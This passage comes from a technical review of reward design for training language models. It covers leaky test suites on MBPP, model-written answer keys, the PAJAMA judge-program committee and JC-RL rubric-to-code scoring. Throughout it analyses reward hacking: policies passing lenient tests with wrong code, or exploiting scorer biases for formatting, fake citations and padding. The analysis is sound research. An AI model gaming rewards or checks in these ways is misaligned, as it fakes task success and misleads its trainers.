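Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 short Python exercises from MBPP, a widely used set. In the leaky arm, a program earned its reward by passing the exercise's original tests, usually about three. In the hardened arm, it had to pass roughly a hundred other tests that a later project, MBPP+, generated for the same exercise. The arms were otherwise identical, including the 400 training steps and the five random seeds in each. Before seeing the data, Zhang preregistered the hypothesis and threshold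 for the main comparison. The leak would count as harmless on average if the results could rule out a loss of 1.5 percentage points or more on exercises outside the training set.

The results ruled it out. During training, the leaky arm received 8.37 points more reward than the hardened arm. Zhang then scored both arms with the harder tests on 292 held-out exercises, and the leaky arm scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 on the gap. Two more small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, also stayed within the margin.

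About 15% of the rewarded programs in the leaky arm failed the harder tests. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of them and ruled that 48% were actually wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The rest failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the harder tests or inputs that broke the exercise's rules. The estimate depends heavily on one person's rulings, and it was 69% under the first version of the review rules.

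Rewarding so many buggy programs did little harm, partly because GRPO could seldom favour them over correct ones. If a correct program and a wrong one in the same group both pass, they earn the same advantage, so training does not push the model from one towards the other. Wrong programs received all of the positive advantage only in groups where no correct program passed, which were about 12% of the groups with at least one pass. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives also stayed flat during training, and a search for programs written to game the tests found none. For most of the exercises that produced many false positives, the untrained models already gave the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the suite rewarded mistakes the models already made and that training did not teach them to look for gaps in the tests.

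This also made the gaps easy to find before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, recorded the share that failed the harder ones. That share correlated at 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training. On exercises where this audit found a gap, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

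The experiment can't show that leaky tests are harmless in general. The models were small, the exercises were short, and training improved the held-out MBPP score by less than three points in either arm, so a leak had little improvement to undo. Five seeds were too few to reliably detect a loss between 0.2 and 1.5 points. Zhang also ran two of the models for 800 steps and saw no growth in false positives, but for one of them a modest rise could easily have gone undetected. On held-out exercises where the audit found a leak, the leaky arm did 1.6 points worse with the first model and 1.4 points better with the second, so there is no clear evidence that leaks hurt performance on those exercises either.

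The original suite also let through fairly few wrong programs. Judged by the harder tests, its precision was around 85%, or about 93% if only the programs that Zhang ruled wrong count against it. TACO's precision was 61% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 18% on the hardest problems. Zhang cites controlled arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues deliberately added systematic false positives and found that some patterns of error made training collapse. A suite that is adequate for short exercises could therefore still seriously harm training on hard problems.

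### Recognising a right answer and listing them all

MBPP's original tests are too lenient, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that the answer keys and test suites models write from a description alone reject a large share of correct answers.

In their simplest experiment, Chen and colleagues gave a model 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The model either listed every word that fit or judged the words one at a time. They scored both methods with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect answer. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, judging scored between 0.60 and 0.77, while listing scored between 0.26 and 0.48. The models could see all the candidates and needed no outside knowledge, so the difficulty lay in producing the whole set at once.

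The models did far better when they wrote the rule as a Python function and the computer applied it. The three models tested this way scored at least 0.98, higher than when they judged the words themselves. Letting a model reason before answering also helped, raising GPT-5.1's score for listing from 0.67 to 0.98, close to its score for judging. The Python results support using judge code for hard constraints, since a constraint like "contains a double letter" is already a complete rule that the model only has to restate in code.

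A written description of a program's behaviour is not a complete rule in that sense. Chen and colleagues had the Qwen2.5 models write test suites for 164 short programming tasks without a reference solution, then ran the suites on programs already known to be correct or incorrect. The suites rejected 94% to 98% of the wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. The same models did much better when they read each program and judged it directly, with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90. Reasoning helped less reliably here than with the word lists. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8's suites accepted 79% of the correct programs, up from 49%, but GPT-5.1's suites did not improve.

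Most of the faulty suites tested sensible inputs but expected the wrong outputs. Chen and colleagues examined 164 suites written by the 14-billion-parameter model and found that 70% ran without crashing but rejected a known correct solution. They then ran that solution on the model's inputs and replaced each wrong expected output with the solution's output. This raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%, and the usable suites still caught about 95% of wrong programs. The suites that remained unusable contained invented requirements, such as an error message for inputs not mentioned in the task. HardTestGen and Themis avoid wrong expected outputs by taking them from human-written solutions. Both approaches require a known solution.

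Reviewing a model-written answer key is also unlikely to reveal missing answers. Chen and colleagues took correct lists of synonyms, added two wrong words to some and removed two correct words from others, and asked models to fix them. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters caught 71% to 86% of the wrong words but restored only 10% to 15% of the missing ones. Missing words are harder to catch because a reviewer has to think of them rather than check words already on the page. The 72-billion-parameter model restored 38%, but mainly by adding words freely. It added more than five unsupported words per list even when the lists were already complete.

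To see how such omissions affect training, Chen and colleagues used model-written keys as a GRPO reward. In one task, the policy had to name a whole number that fits a description, such as a number between 20 and 80 that is divisible by 3 or by 5. The model-written keys included 93% of the right answers and very few wrong ones. Policies trained on them reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for policies trained on complete keys, which did better with all six random seeds.

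The loss was much larger when the policy had to supply a word with a given meaning. The model-written keys contained only about half of the synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database. Policies trained on those keys gave a WordNet synonym 72.6% of the time, compared with 91.1% for policies trained on WordNet's own lists. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because WordNet leaves out some real synonyms and the second group trained on the same lists used to score it.

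Words missing from the key may not be the main cause of the loss. The policy needs only one acceptable word and tends to choose common ones that the key includes, so only about 12% of its correct answers went unrewarded. But before training, about 26% of the answers that the key would have rewarded were wrong by WordNet's standard. Chen and colleagues had also predicted that the keys would push policies away from correct words missing from the keys and narrow the range of answers, but neither happened. An incomplete key might do more harm on a task that needs many different good answers.

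A checker for problems with several valid outputs doesn't need a complete list of them if it has a rule to test each output against. Ruth's user supplied a rule for the condolence note's length, but not for its warmth. To check warmth, code needs a definition of it before the note is written. A judge model only has to recognise warmth in the note it is given, though a policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes too.

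## A committee of programs in place of a judge model: PAJAMA

Any single program that scores warmth or relevance will often be wrong, but some mistakes may cancel out across many programs that measure different things. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) tested this idea in *Codifying the Judge* with PAJAMA, a system in which a language model writes dozens of short scoring programs that vote on which of two answers is better.

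PAJAMA uses the same programs for every prompt in a dataset, and they score general qualities that good answers tend to share. The programs receive the prompt as well as the answer, but none is written for Ruth's request, so none would specifically check that a condolence note leaves religion out.

### Writing the programs

Huang and colleagues chose ten such qualities: relevance, readability, completeness, signs of factual accuracy, logical coherence, conciseness, visible reasoning, calibrated confidence, formatting and specific evidence. They call each description a rubric, though each covers only one quality and is closer to a single criterion. They kept only qualities they could express as code, and also drew on the explanations judge models generated for their verdicts.

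Most of these are semantic constraints, so the code can only compute a proxy. The description of factual accuracy, for example, lists citations, names, dates and suitable hedging as things for the programmer to look for, but none of these establishes whether a claim is true.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs for each dataset, or eight for each quality, according to the project page for *Codifying the Judge*. Each prompt described one quality and included ten example pairs with the better answer marked. The programs could use ordinary Python libraries but no machine-learning ones. A set of 80 cost about $7. PAJAMA then dropped programs whose text was too similar to other programs.

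One of the programs scores logical coherence. It counts the words in different parts of an answer and compares the counts using cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = Σ u_i v_i / (√(Σ u_i²) √(Σ v_i²))

Here u_i and v_i are the number of times word *i* occurs in each part. The result is 0 if the parts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. "The bridge is closed. Take a ferry." scores 0, although the second sentence follows sensibly from the first. "The bridge is closed. The bridge is open." scores 0.75 despite the contradiction. So this part of the program measures whether an answer keeps using the same words, which coherent answers often do.

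The program combines this with other features, using weights the language model chose, and deducts points for contradictions and cut-off endings. It can't call a language model, so it has to detect contradictions from surface wording too.

### From scores to a verdict

Because the programs use different scales, PAJAMA rescales each program's scores to run from 0 to 1. If a program's scores for the two answers differ by more than its threshold, the program votes for the answer with the higher score. Otherwise it abstains.

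PAJAMA sets each program's threshold, between 0 and 0.14, to maximise that program's accuracy on labelled validation pairs (500 for most datasets, 170 for the smallest). It discards programs that do worse than chance and keeps the most accurate of the rest, which left committees of 8 to 21 programs.

Suppose PAJAMA compares two drafts of the note to Ruth. Draft A is a paragraph about Henry, and draft B sets out offers of help as a bulleted list. Four programs might vote like this:

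| Program | Rescaled scores (A, B) | Difference | Threshold | Vote | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.70, 0.40 | +0.30 | 0.05 | A | 80% |
| Readability | 0.50, 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.04 | B | 70% |
| Formatting | 0.10, 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 | B | 60% |
| Coherence | 0.52, 0.50 | +0.02 | 0.06 | none | not needed |

Draft B would win a simple majority vote by two to one. PAJAMA instead gives more weight to programs that it estimates to be more accurate. If the programs make their mistakes independently, a vote from a program with accuracy *a* multiplies the odds on its choice by a/(1−a). Starting from even odds, the odds that draft A is better are

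(0.8/0.2) × (0.3/0.7) × (0.4/0.6) = 8/7

which is a probability of 53%. Draft A wins narrowly, and because the probability is so close to 50%, PAJAMA may send the pair to a judge model.

The accuracy estimates behind these weights come from weak supervision, a family of methods for combining unreliable labels without knowing the right ones. The methods rely on how often the labellers agree. Let m_j = 2a_j − 1, so that a program that guesses at random has m_j = 0. Let c_ij be the share of pairs on which programs *i* and *j* agree minus the share on which they disagree. If their mistakes are independent, c_ij = m_i m_j, and with three programs that do better than chance,

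m_1 = √(c_12 c_13 / c_23)

In the example, the relevance and readability programs would agree on 62% of pairs, relevance and formatting on 56%, and readability and formatting on 54%, so the three values of c are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. Then m_1 is 0.6, which gives the relevance program an accuracy of 80%, calculated without any labelled pairs. Standard software such as Snorkel extends the idea to larger committees whose programs can abstain.

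Weighting of this kind helped in an earlier version of PAJAMA. In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) combined 52 programs written by GPT-4o and reached 82.2% accuracy on one dataset, a 5.2% improvement over a majority vote among the same programs.

### Programs that make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption. Three independent programs that are each right 70% of the time reach 78.4% by majority vote:

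0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If two of the three programs always vote alike, they decide every pair, and the majority is right only 70% of the time. Weighting the votes can lower accuracy further, because the method may treat the agreement between those two programs as evidence that both are accurate.

PAJAMA's programs seem to share many of their mistakes. Huang and colleagues drew programs at random and averaged the results over five datasets. One program was right 62.1% of the time, three together 67.8%, twenty 71.1% and fifty 71.4%. If the programs' mistakes were independent, a majority vote of fifty programs with 62% accuracy would be right about 96% of the time.

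Choosing which programs to include helped more than adding more programs. The final committees had about 15 programs on average and reached 78.1%, nearly seven points more than fifty programs drawn at random. Much of the difference probably comes from selecting programs on labelled pairs, though removing near-duplicates may account for some of it.

Accuracy barely changed when the team used only 5% of the validation set to fit the committee's weights, which weak supervision can fit without labels. The paper argues from this result that a few dozen labelled pairs are enough, but the programs in the committee stayed fixed, so the test doesn't show that a few dozen pairs would be enough to choose them.

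### Accuracy and speed

Huang and colleagues tested the committees on five sets of answer pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the average weighted by the number of test pairs:

| Dataset | Source of test labels | PAJAMA | OLMo-2-13B | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-5 Thinking | PAJAMA minus GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 81.13 | 85.68 | 97.97 | 95.08 | −13.95 |
| PandaLM | people | 70.38 | 75.17 | 81.88 | 82.64 | −12.26 |
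| MultiPref | people | 72.23 | 58.76 | 74.94 | 68.35 | +3.88 |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 88.78 | 95.08 | 98.64 | 96.42 | −7.64 |
| Preference-700K | people and models | 67.82 | 66.26 | 72.10 | 72.12 | −4.30 |
| Average | | 78.11 | 79.70 | 87.77 | 85.72 | −7.61 |

On average, PAJAMA performed nearly as well as OLMo-2-13B, a judge model with 13 billion parameters, and was about 47 times as fast. Its programs judged 439 pairs per second on 24 processor threads, while OLMo-2-13B judged 9.3 per second on one graphics card. GPT-5 Thinking judged one pair every ten seconds.

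GPT-4.1 was a more accurate judge than GPT-5 Thinking, averaging 87.68%. Qwen2.5-14B, which ran on the same graphics card as OLMo-2-13B, scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1. PAJAMA was almost ten points behind both.

The programs trail judge models most on JudgeLM, where good judge models reproduce nearly all of GPT-4's labels. The gap is smaller on Preference-700K, where even strong judge models agree with only about 72% of the labels, which limits their lead. On MultiPref, the programs beat GPT-5 Thinking but not GPT-4.1 or Qwen2.5-14B.

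A mismatch in labels probably lowered the committee's accuracy on PandaLM. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the pairs used to choose the programs, while people labelled the test pairs. The committee also abstained on 10.5% of the test pairs, which PAJAMA then decided at random. Assuming half of those guesses were right, the committee's accuracy on the remaining pairs was still only about 73%.

These tests leave out some of the hardest comparisons. Huang and colleagues removed ties and pairs that differed only slightly in quality, according to an earlier draft with the same accuracy figures. They also removed maths and coding prompts because they thought execution or symbolic checks suited those prompts better.

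### Changing the instructions, the writer and the dataset

When Huang and colleagues had Claude write 80 programs without the ten descriptions, only six to eight survived filtering and selection for each dataset. Accuracy fell from 81.1% to 66.6% on JudgeLM and from 88.8% to 82.1% on Prometheus, but it barely changed on Preference-700K and rose by about a point on PandaLM.

The model that writes the programs also affects accuracy. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower on Prometheus and 8.3 points lower on JudgeLM when GPT-4o wrote them instead of Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on JudgeLM but was 6.3 points lower on Prometheus.

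PAJAMA lost only 1.6 points on average when it used programs written for a different dataset, and it lost less than two points in 15 of 20 combinations. The programs written for Preference-700K transferred worst, losing 6.9 points on JudgeLM. But each time, PAJAMA chose the committee and thresholds again using labelled pairs from the new dataset. A developer could therefore reuse the library of programs, but these results don't show that a finished committee would work on another dataset without new labels.

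The programs' strong transfer is also consistent with how general they are. A program that counts specific details may be as useful on one dataset as on another, but it can't identify which details a particular user asked for. PAJAMA lacks prompt-specific criteria like those that helped the judge models of Gunjal and colleagues.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a judge model

PAJAMA can identify uncertain pairs in two ways. It can measure the variance of the votes, which is high when the programs disagree. It can also use the estimated probability, such as the 53% for draft A, and send a pair to a judge model if that probability is too close to 50%. Both methods use votes the system has already collected, so they require almost no extra computation.

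Combining the programs with a weak judge model worked better than using either alone. OLMo-2-7B was right on 75.0% of pairs by itself, and the programs on 78.1%. When PAJAMA sent the least certain 32% of pairs to OLMo-2-7B, accuracy rose to 80.0%, and the system ran 2.9 times as fast as the judge model alone. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 81.3% at 2.2 times the speed.

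Letting the programs decide some pairs makes a strong judge model faster but less accurate. Accuracy was 87.7% when Qwen2.5-14B judged every pair and 84.8% when the programs decided 58% of them.

Choosing pairs for the judge by vote variance or estimated probability worked better than choosing them at random or picking those with long prompts or answers. The team also trained ModernBERT, a small language model, to decide which pairs needed the judge. With 2,170 labelled examples it barely beat random choice, and with 78,930 it did about as well as the programs' own signals.

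An ideal router that could identify the wrong verdicts would do better than any of these. Disagreement among the programs can't reveal a mistake they all share. If every program preferred the bulleted condolence note, PAJAMA would assign high confidence to that verdict and wouldn't send the pair to the judge model.

### Formatting, fake citations and order

To test for bias, Huang and colleagues took pairs of answers of similar quality, changed one answer in a way that shouldn't matter, and measured how often the verdict flipped. They added headings and emojis, fake citations, gendered wording or padding. In a separate test, they swapped the order of the two answers.

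PAJAMA's verdict flipped 12.1% of the time on average across the five tests, less often than the verdicts of any of the nine judge models. Gemma-3-12B came closest, at 13.7%. PAJAMA's advantage comes entirely from the test that swaps the order of the answers. Its programs score each answer separately, so the swap never changes the verdict, while the judge models' verdicts flipped in 40% to 94% of cases. On the other four tests, PAJAMA's verdict flipped 15.1% of the time on average, compared with 6.1% for Gemma-3-12B, and six of the nine judge models did better than PAJAMA.

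Programs can still be biased towards one position if their designers handle ties badly. The 2025 version had no abstentions and counted a tie as a vote for the second answer, which may explain why 14% of its verdicts depended on the order of the answers.

PAJAMA did worst on formatting. Headings, bullets and emojis flipped 23.1% of its verdicts, a higher share than for any of the judge models. Fake citations flipped 20.3%. Both results make sense, since the programmer's instructions included rewarding lists and headers and treating citations as a sign of reliability.

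The programs' biases are visible in the code and can be edited out, unlike a judge model's. The team gave Claude Code, a coding agent, a list of the four biases and had it revise the programs. Among other changes, it removed bonuses for numbered lists, bullets and headings that end in a colon. Flips due to formatting fell to 13.7%, but the answer with the added formatting won slightly more often than before (53.3%, up from 48.9%). The paper doesn't give the edited programs' accuracy on the preference datasets, so it's unclear whether the edits also removed some useful signals.

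### Training a reward model on the verdicts

PAJAMA's verdict says which of two answers is better, while GRPO needs a score for every answer. Huang and colleagues bridge the gap by using the verdicts to train a reward model, a language model that reads one answer and returns a number. They had the programs relabel 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets and trained Qwen2.5-3B on the results with the Bradley–Terry objective. This assumes that

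P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores one point more than B, the model gives it a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores to make the programs' verdicts as probable as possible.

A reward model would therefore still have to score every answer during reinforcement learning. The savings come from labelling, which cost about $7 per dataset instead of roughly $300 to $360 with GPT-4. The reward models were somewhat more accurate than the committees that labelled their training data. On held-out pairs from Prometheus, the reward model reached 92.2% accuracy, compared with 88.8% for the committee and 97.2% for a model trained on GPT-4's labels.

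The team then tested the reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a model scores the better of two answers higher. Its Chat Hard category includes pairs designed to make the worse answer look attractive, and its Reasoning category covers maths and programming. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Training data and labels (2026) | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
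|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, GPT-4 | 68.4 | 38.8 | 55.7 | 46.0 | 52.2 |
| Prometheus, PAJAMA | 79.3 | 30.0 | 60.6 | 53.4 | 55.8 |
| JudgeLM, GPT-4 | 67.9 | 38.8 | 65.1 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| JudgeLM, PAJAMA | 67.9 | 44.5 | 72.9 | 61.0 | 61.6 |

PAJAMA's labels gave the higher average on both datasets, but all four models did worse than chance on Chat Hard. In one part of that category, the worse answer responds to a similar but different request. The model trained on PAJAMA's Prometheus labels chose correctly on 14.9% of these pairs, against 39.6% for the model trained on GPT-4's labels. A program that measures relevance by word overlap would have trouble with such pairs, and the reward model seems to have learned the same weakness.

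JudgeLM's gains in Reasoning come mostly from the maths pairs, where the score rose from 83.0% to 97.5%. On the programming pairs, the models trained on PAJAMA's labels performed at about chance, so the gains in Reasoning don't show that the programs can check reasoning.

The results from 2025 were less favourable. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o's programs to label the data and trained Gemma-2B on the verdicts. Some programs called small language models to check facts or detect hate speech, so they weren't entirely free of models. In this table, the figure for the judge model's labels comes first and the figure for the programs' labels second:

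| Training data (2025) | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | 91.9 / 75.0 | 38.4 / 40.6 | 82.3 / 59.5 |
| JudgeLM | 95.3 / 66.8 | 48.7 / 57.4 | 73.7 / 45.7 |
| PandaLM | 94.4 / 83.2 | 42.4 / 31.9 | 79.6 / 58.5 |

Training on the programs' labels gave better results only on Chat Hard, and only for two of the three datasets. The results were 11 to 29 points worse on Chat and 21 to 28 points worse on Reasoning. On Safety, Gemma-2B did 2.7% worse after training on the programs' labels for the Prometheus dataset than it had before.

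Better programs explain only part of the change between the two versions. On Prometheus, the scores from program labels barely changed between 2025 and 2026 for Chat and Reasoning, while the scores from GPT-4's labels fell from 91.9% to 68.4% for Chat and from 82.3% to 55.7% for Reasoning. The 2026 experiment used a different base model and about a third as many training pairs. The newer programs therefore beat a much weaker baseline, and it isn't clear that they would have beaten the old one.

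Neither paper trains a policy on the resulting reward, so the accuracy figures don't show how well the programs would withstand reward hacking. A policy could easily learn to add the headings, bullets and emojis that changed verdicts in the bias test. The reward model might pick up the programs' preference for this formatting, or only part of it. A system called JC-RL puts judge code directly into the training loop, where a policy could exploit the programs themselves.

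## Subjective tasks scored wholly by code: JC-RL

Judge-code-guided reinforcement learning, or JC-RL, trains a policy on creative writing and conversation without calling a judge model. A coding model turns the rubric for each prompt into a Python program, which computes the reward. VerIF used a judge model for semantic constraints, but JC-RL checks those with code too. *Compiling the Subjective* (Chauhan, 2026) describes the system in a review of ways to train models on tasks with no single right answer. The review summarises another team's experiments, so its figures for JC-RL are second-hand.

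### From a rubric to a scorer

The coding model, called the Judge Code Generator, writes a separate scoring function for each training prompt. It can be a large model such as DeepSeek-V3. JC-RL runs each function in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can't do damage.

Chauhan doesn't reproduce any of the generated code, but it is easy to imagine an example. Suppose a user asks for a titled scene of at most 300 words in which a lighthouse keeper opens a letter. The keeper is grieving, but the scene mustn't say so. From a rubric with nine criteria, a model might write something like this:

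```python
import re

NAMED = {"grief", "grieving", "sad", "sorrow", "mourning"}
SENSES = {"cold", "dark", "salt", "smell", "silence", "rough"}

def words(scene):
    return re.findall(r"[a-z]+", scene.lower())

def mentions_letter(scene):
    return "letter" in words(scene)

def grief_unnamed(scene):
    return not NAMED & set(words(scene))

def sensory_detail(scene):
    return len(SENSES & set(words(scene))) >= 2

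CRITERIA = [mentions_letter, grief_unnamed, sensory_detail]  # and six more

def excess(scene):
    return min(1, max(0, len(words(scene)) - 300) / 300)

def score(scene):
    if not scene.startswith("Title: "):
        return -1
    average = sum(c(scene) for c in CRITERIA) / len(CRITERIA)
    return average - excess(scene)
```

The code does a reasonable job of checking that the scene never names the keeper's grief. It has no way to check that he is grieving. Compare these two passages, each from a scene with a title:

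- "The keeper opened the letter. It was from the electricity company. The room was cold and dark."
- "Her letter smelled of salt. He set two cups on the table, then put one back."

The passage about the electricity company passes all three criteria shown. The other passage fails on sensory detail because "smelled" isn't on the list.

The scoring function starts with a format gate, which gives any scene without a title the lowest score and skips the other checks. According to Chauhan, JC-RL also gives a minimum score to answers that break the required format. *RLAR* (2026), which describes another system for choosing rewards, sets the reward to zero if the policy does not put its reasoning inside the required tags.

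A gate that penalizes one answer can change how GRPO treats the others in its group. Suppose four scenes pass 6, 6, 5 and 5 of the nine criteria. Their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the last scene has no title and gets −1 as its reward, the advantages become +0.63, +0.63, +0.47 and −1.73. Training now makes the third scene more likely instead of less, though the scene itself hasn't changed. While format errors are common, the policy mainly learns to avoid them. Chauhan suspects that such jumps in the reward could cause a "seesaw effect", in which instruction following improves at the expense of creativity, or the reverse.

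JC-RL's offline mode, Off-JCG, prepares all the scoring functions before training begins. An online mode would presumably write them during training, but Chauhan doesn't describe one or give results for it. The timing matters because a policy's faults change as it learns. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes both options for criteria that a judge model applies. In the offline version, a model compares an answer from the starting policy with one from a policy already trained on an ordinary rubric reward, and writes a fixed set of criteria based on the differences. The online version writes new criteria at every training step from the current policy's answers. Doing the same with judge code would mean calling the coding model throughout training, which would reduce the savings.

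### Penalties for padding and invention

JC-RL also adds scripts that deduct points for verbosity and hallucination (made-up information), which Chauhan calls "code scaling". These deductions are meant to reduce what a policy gains from reward hacking. For example, if a policy can pass more keyword checks by writing more, a length penalty reduces the gain.

In the lighthouse example, a scene of 360 words loses 0.2 points. This enforces the user's limit, but length is only a proxy for verbosity, because a 1,000-word explanation can contain less padding than a 200-word scene. *RLAR* left out a length penalty because longer answers weren't consistently better or worse. A judge model can assess the content instead. In one variant tested in *Eat Your Precision*, a model receives the answer in small units and decides whether each is necessary and factually correct.

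The size of the penalty also matters. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives a formula for rubric rewards that allows negative weights:

r = Σ w_k z_k / Σ max(w_k, 0)

Here z_k is 1 if criterion *k* applies to the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and w_k is the criterion's weight. Penalties have negative weights, which the denominator excludes, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and avoids the penalties scores 1. Suppose there are nine criteria with a weight of 1 and a padding penalty with a weight of −2. An answer that passes six criteria without padding scores 6/9. If padding it would satisfy the other three, its score would rise to 7/9, so padding would still increase the policy's reward.

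Hallucination is harder to detect with code alone. If the task is to summarise a document, a script can flag numbers in the summary that don't appear in the document. It would wrongly flag "12" if the document had "a dozen", and it would accept "profits fell by 12%" if the document had "profits rose by 12%". Without a source to compare against, a script can only look for signs such as overconfident wording. In fiction, the writer is supposed to make things up. Chauhan doesn't explain how JC-RL's scripts detect hallucination or how much they helped.

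### Comparison with a generative reward model

The main comparison is with a generative reward model, a judge model that writes its reasoning before giving a score. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes one for storytelling that explains why one story is better than another. Chauhan reports that on creative writing benchmarks, a policy trained with Off-JCG scored 70.05 and one trained with a generative reward model scored 72.72. Training with code was more than twice as fast.

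Most of the time saved comes from not running the judge. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that judge calls account for most of the training time, whereas the rubrics only have to be written once. The functions in JC-RL run in milliseconds. If the rest of training took equally long in both runs, a more than twofold speed-up implies that the generative reward model took over half the time in its run. In VerIF, where scoring took about 80% of each step, eliminating it would make training about five times as fast.

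The difference in quality is harder to interpret, because Chauhan doesn't give the policy's score before training. If it was 60, code produced 79% of the improvement that the generative reward model did, but if it was 68, only 43%. Chauhan also doesn't report how much the scores varied between training runs, so part of the 2.67-point gap could be chance.

Chauhan also does not say who scored the final answers. If a judge model did, the policy trained with a generative reward model may have had an advantage, since two language models are likely to share some preferences about prose. Human readers might have found a smaller gap, or a larger one if training against the code had given the policy habits that a judge model overlooks.

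Chauhan reports that the team also reused scoring functions generated by a 7-billion-parameter model to successfully train models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, including models with different architectures. Reuse is technically simple because a scoring function needs only the text of an answer, whichever model wrote it. It also avoids the work of writing new code for each training run.

But the same code may work less well on a stronger policy. If a larger model already passes nearly every check, its answers provide little training signal for GRPO. A larger model may also satisfy a check in ways the smaller one never tried. Chauhan gives no separate scores for the larger models, so it isn't clear whether they gained as much.

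### Scoring one criterion out of nine

JC-RL's theoretical result is that a policy can learn from a reward that checks only one of nine criteria, chosen at random. Chauhan calls this a partial reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) uses the term differently, for a nonrandom reward that gives 0.5 points for each constraint an answer satisfies.

Let c_j(y) be 1 if answer *y* passes criterion *j* and 0 otherwise. The full reward is the average:

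r(y) = (c_1(y) + c_2(y) + … + c_9(y)) / 9

Now choose a criterion J at random, giving each of the nine the same chance, and use c_J(y) as the reward. An answer that passes six criteria gets 1 in six of the nine cases and 0 in the other three, so its expected reward is 6/9. In general,

E[c_J(y)] = Σ_j (1/9) c_j(y) = r(y)

The plain policy gradient, known as REINFORCE, multiplies the reward by ∇ log π(y | x), the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters to make answer *y* to prompt *x* more likely. Because the reward enters only as a multiplier, replacing it with a random value that has the same expectation leaves the expected update unchanged:

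E[c_J(y) ∇ log π(y | x)] = E[r(y) ∇ log π(y | x)]

The proof that the estimate is unbiased in this sense requires that the choice of criterion not depend on the answer, and that the criteria either have equal weights or be drawn in proportion to their weights. With the weights used earlier for the condolence note (1 each for length, name and religion, and 0.7 for warmth), the system should draw warmth 0.7/3.7, or 19%, of the time.

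Chauhan objects that the proof assumes uniform and independent sampling, whereas real criteria, such as "factual accuracy" and "source attribution", often overlap. Overlap doesn't bias the estimate, because the expected value of a random draw is the average whether or not the criteria are related. If two criteria measure almost the same thing, that quality counts twice, but this also happens when the program checks all nine.

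The single draw is very noisy, though. Take two scenes, one that passes six criteria and one that passes five, and draw a criterion separately for each. The better scene gets the higher reward if it passes its check and the other fails:

6/9 × 4/9 = 8/27

The worse scene gets the higher reward with probability 3/9 × 5/9 = 5/27, and the two scenes tie with probability 14/27. The better scene therefore wins with probability only 8/27, and more than half of the comparisons don't distinguish the two.

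The average difference still equals the true gap between the scenes, (8 − 5)/27 = 1/9. But over *n* comparisons, the average has a standard error of about 0.68/√n, so it takes 38 comparisons for the standard error to fall to the size of the true gap. A training run can average out this noise because it scores many thousands of answers, and small updates limit the harm from any one draw.

Chauhan reports that, in an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, policies trained on one criterion eventually performed as well as policies trained on all nine. This supports the claim for one model, but not for much harder tasks or shorter training runs, where the noise would matter more.

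A partial reward may save little when the checks are already code, because running nine short functions takes hardly longer than running one. It could save more if the coding model wrote fewer functions, but in the offline mode this might mean scoring a prompt on the same criterion throughout training. The noise would then average out only across prompts, and the policy could do badly on the other eight criteria for that prompt without losing reward.

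Drawing criteria at random would save far more with a judge model than with judge code. In Gunjal and colleagues' set-up, a judge model that checked one criterion per answer would make 16 verdicts per prompt instead of 112 to 320.

Choosing criteria by how informative they are may work better than drawing them at random. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) use a model from educational testing that gives each criterion a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. A criterion that every answer passes doesn't help rank them, so there is little point in judging it. Their method scores an answer from its whole pattern of passes and failures instead of adding up points. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, it scored an average of 1.7 points higher than GRPO across four sets of rubrics, and the researchers report that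 it can also stay competitive with fewer calls to the judge. The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, which may not hold if a scene has to be both brief and vivid.

### How GRPO and gates break the proof

The proof applies to the plain policy gradient, but GRPO also subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation.

Subtracting the mean does no serious harm. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard proof that subtracting a baseline leaves the gradient unbiased if the baseline doesn't depend on the answer. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, so adding the same amount to every reward can't make them all more likely, and its effect averages out to zero. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) explains that GRPO uses the group's mean reward as its baseline. That mean includes the answer's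 own reward, so it isn't quite independent of the answer. This scales the expected update by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size, but doesn't change its direction. In a group of four, the update is three quarters of its full size.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because the standard deviation depends on the random draws too. Consider a group that contains only the two scenes from before:

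| Criteria passed | Better scene's advantage, all nine checked | Better scene's expected advantage, one drawn for each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | +1 | +1/9 |
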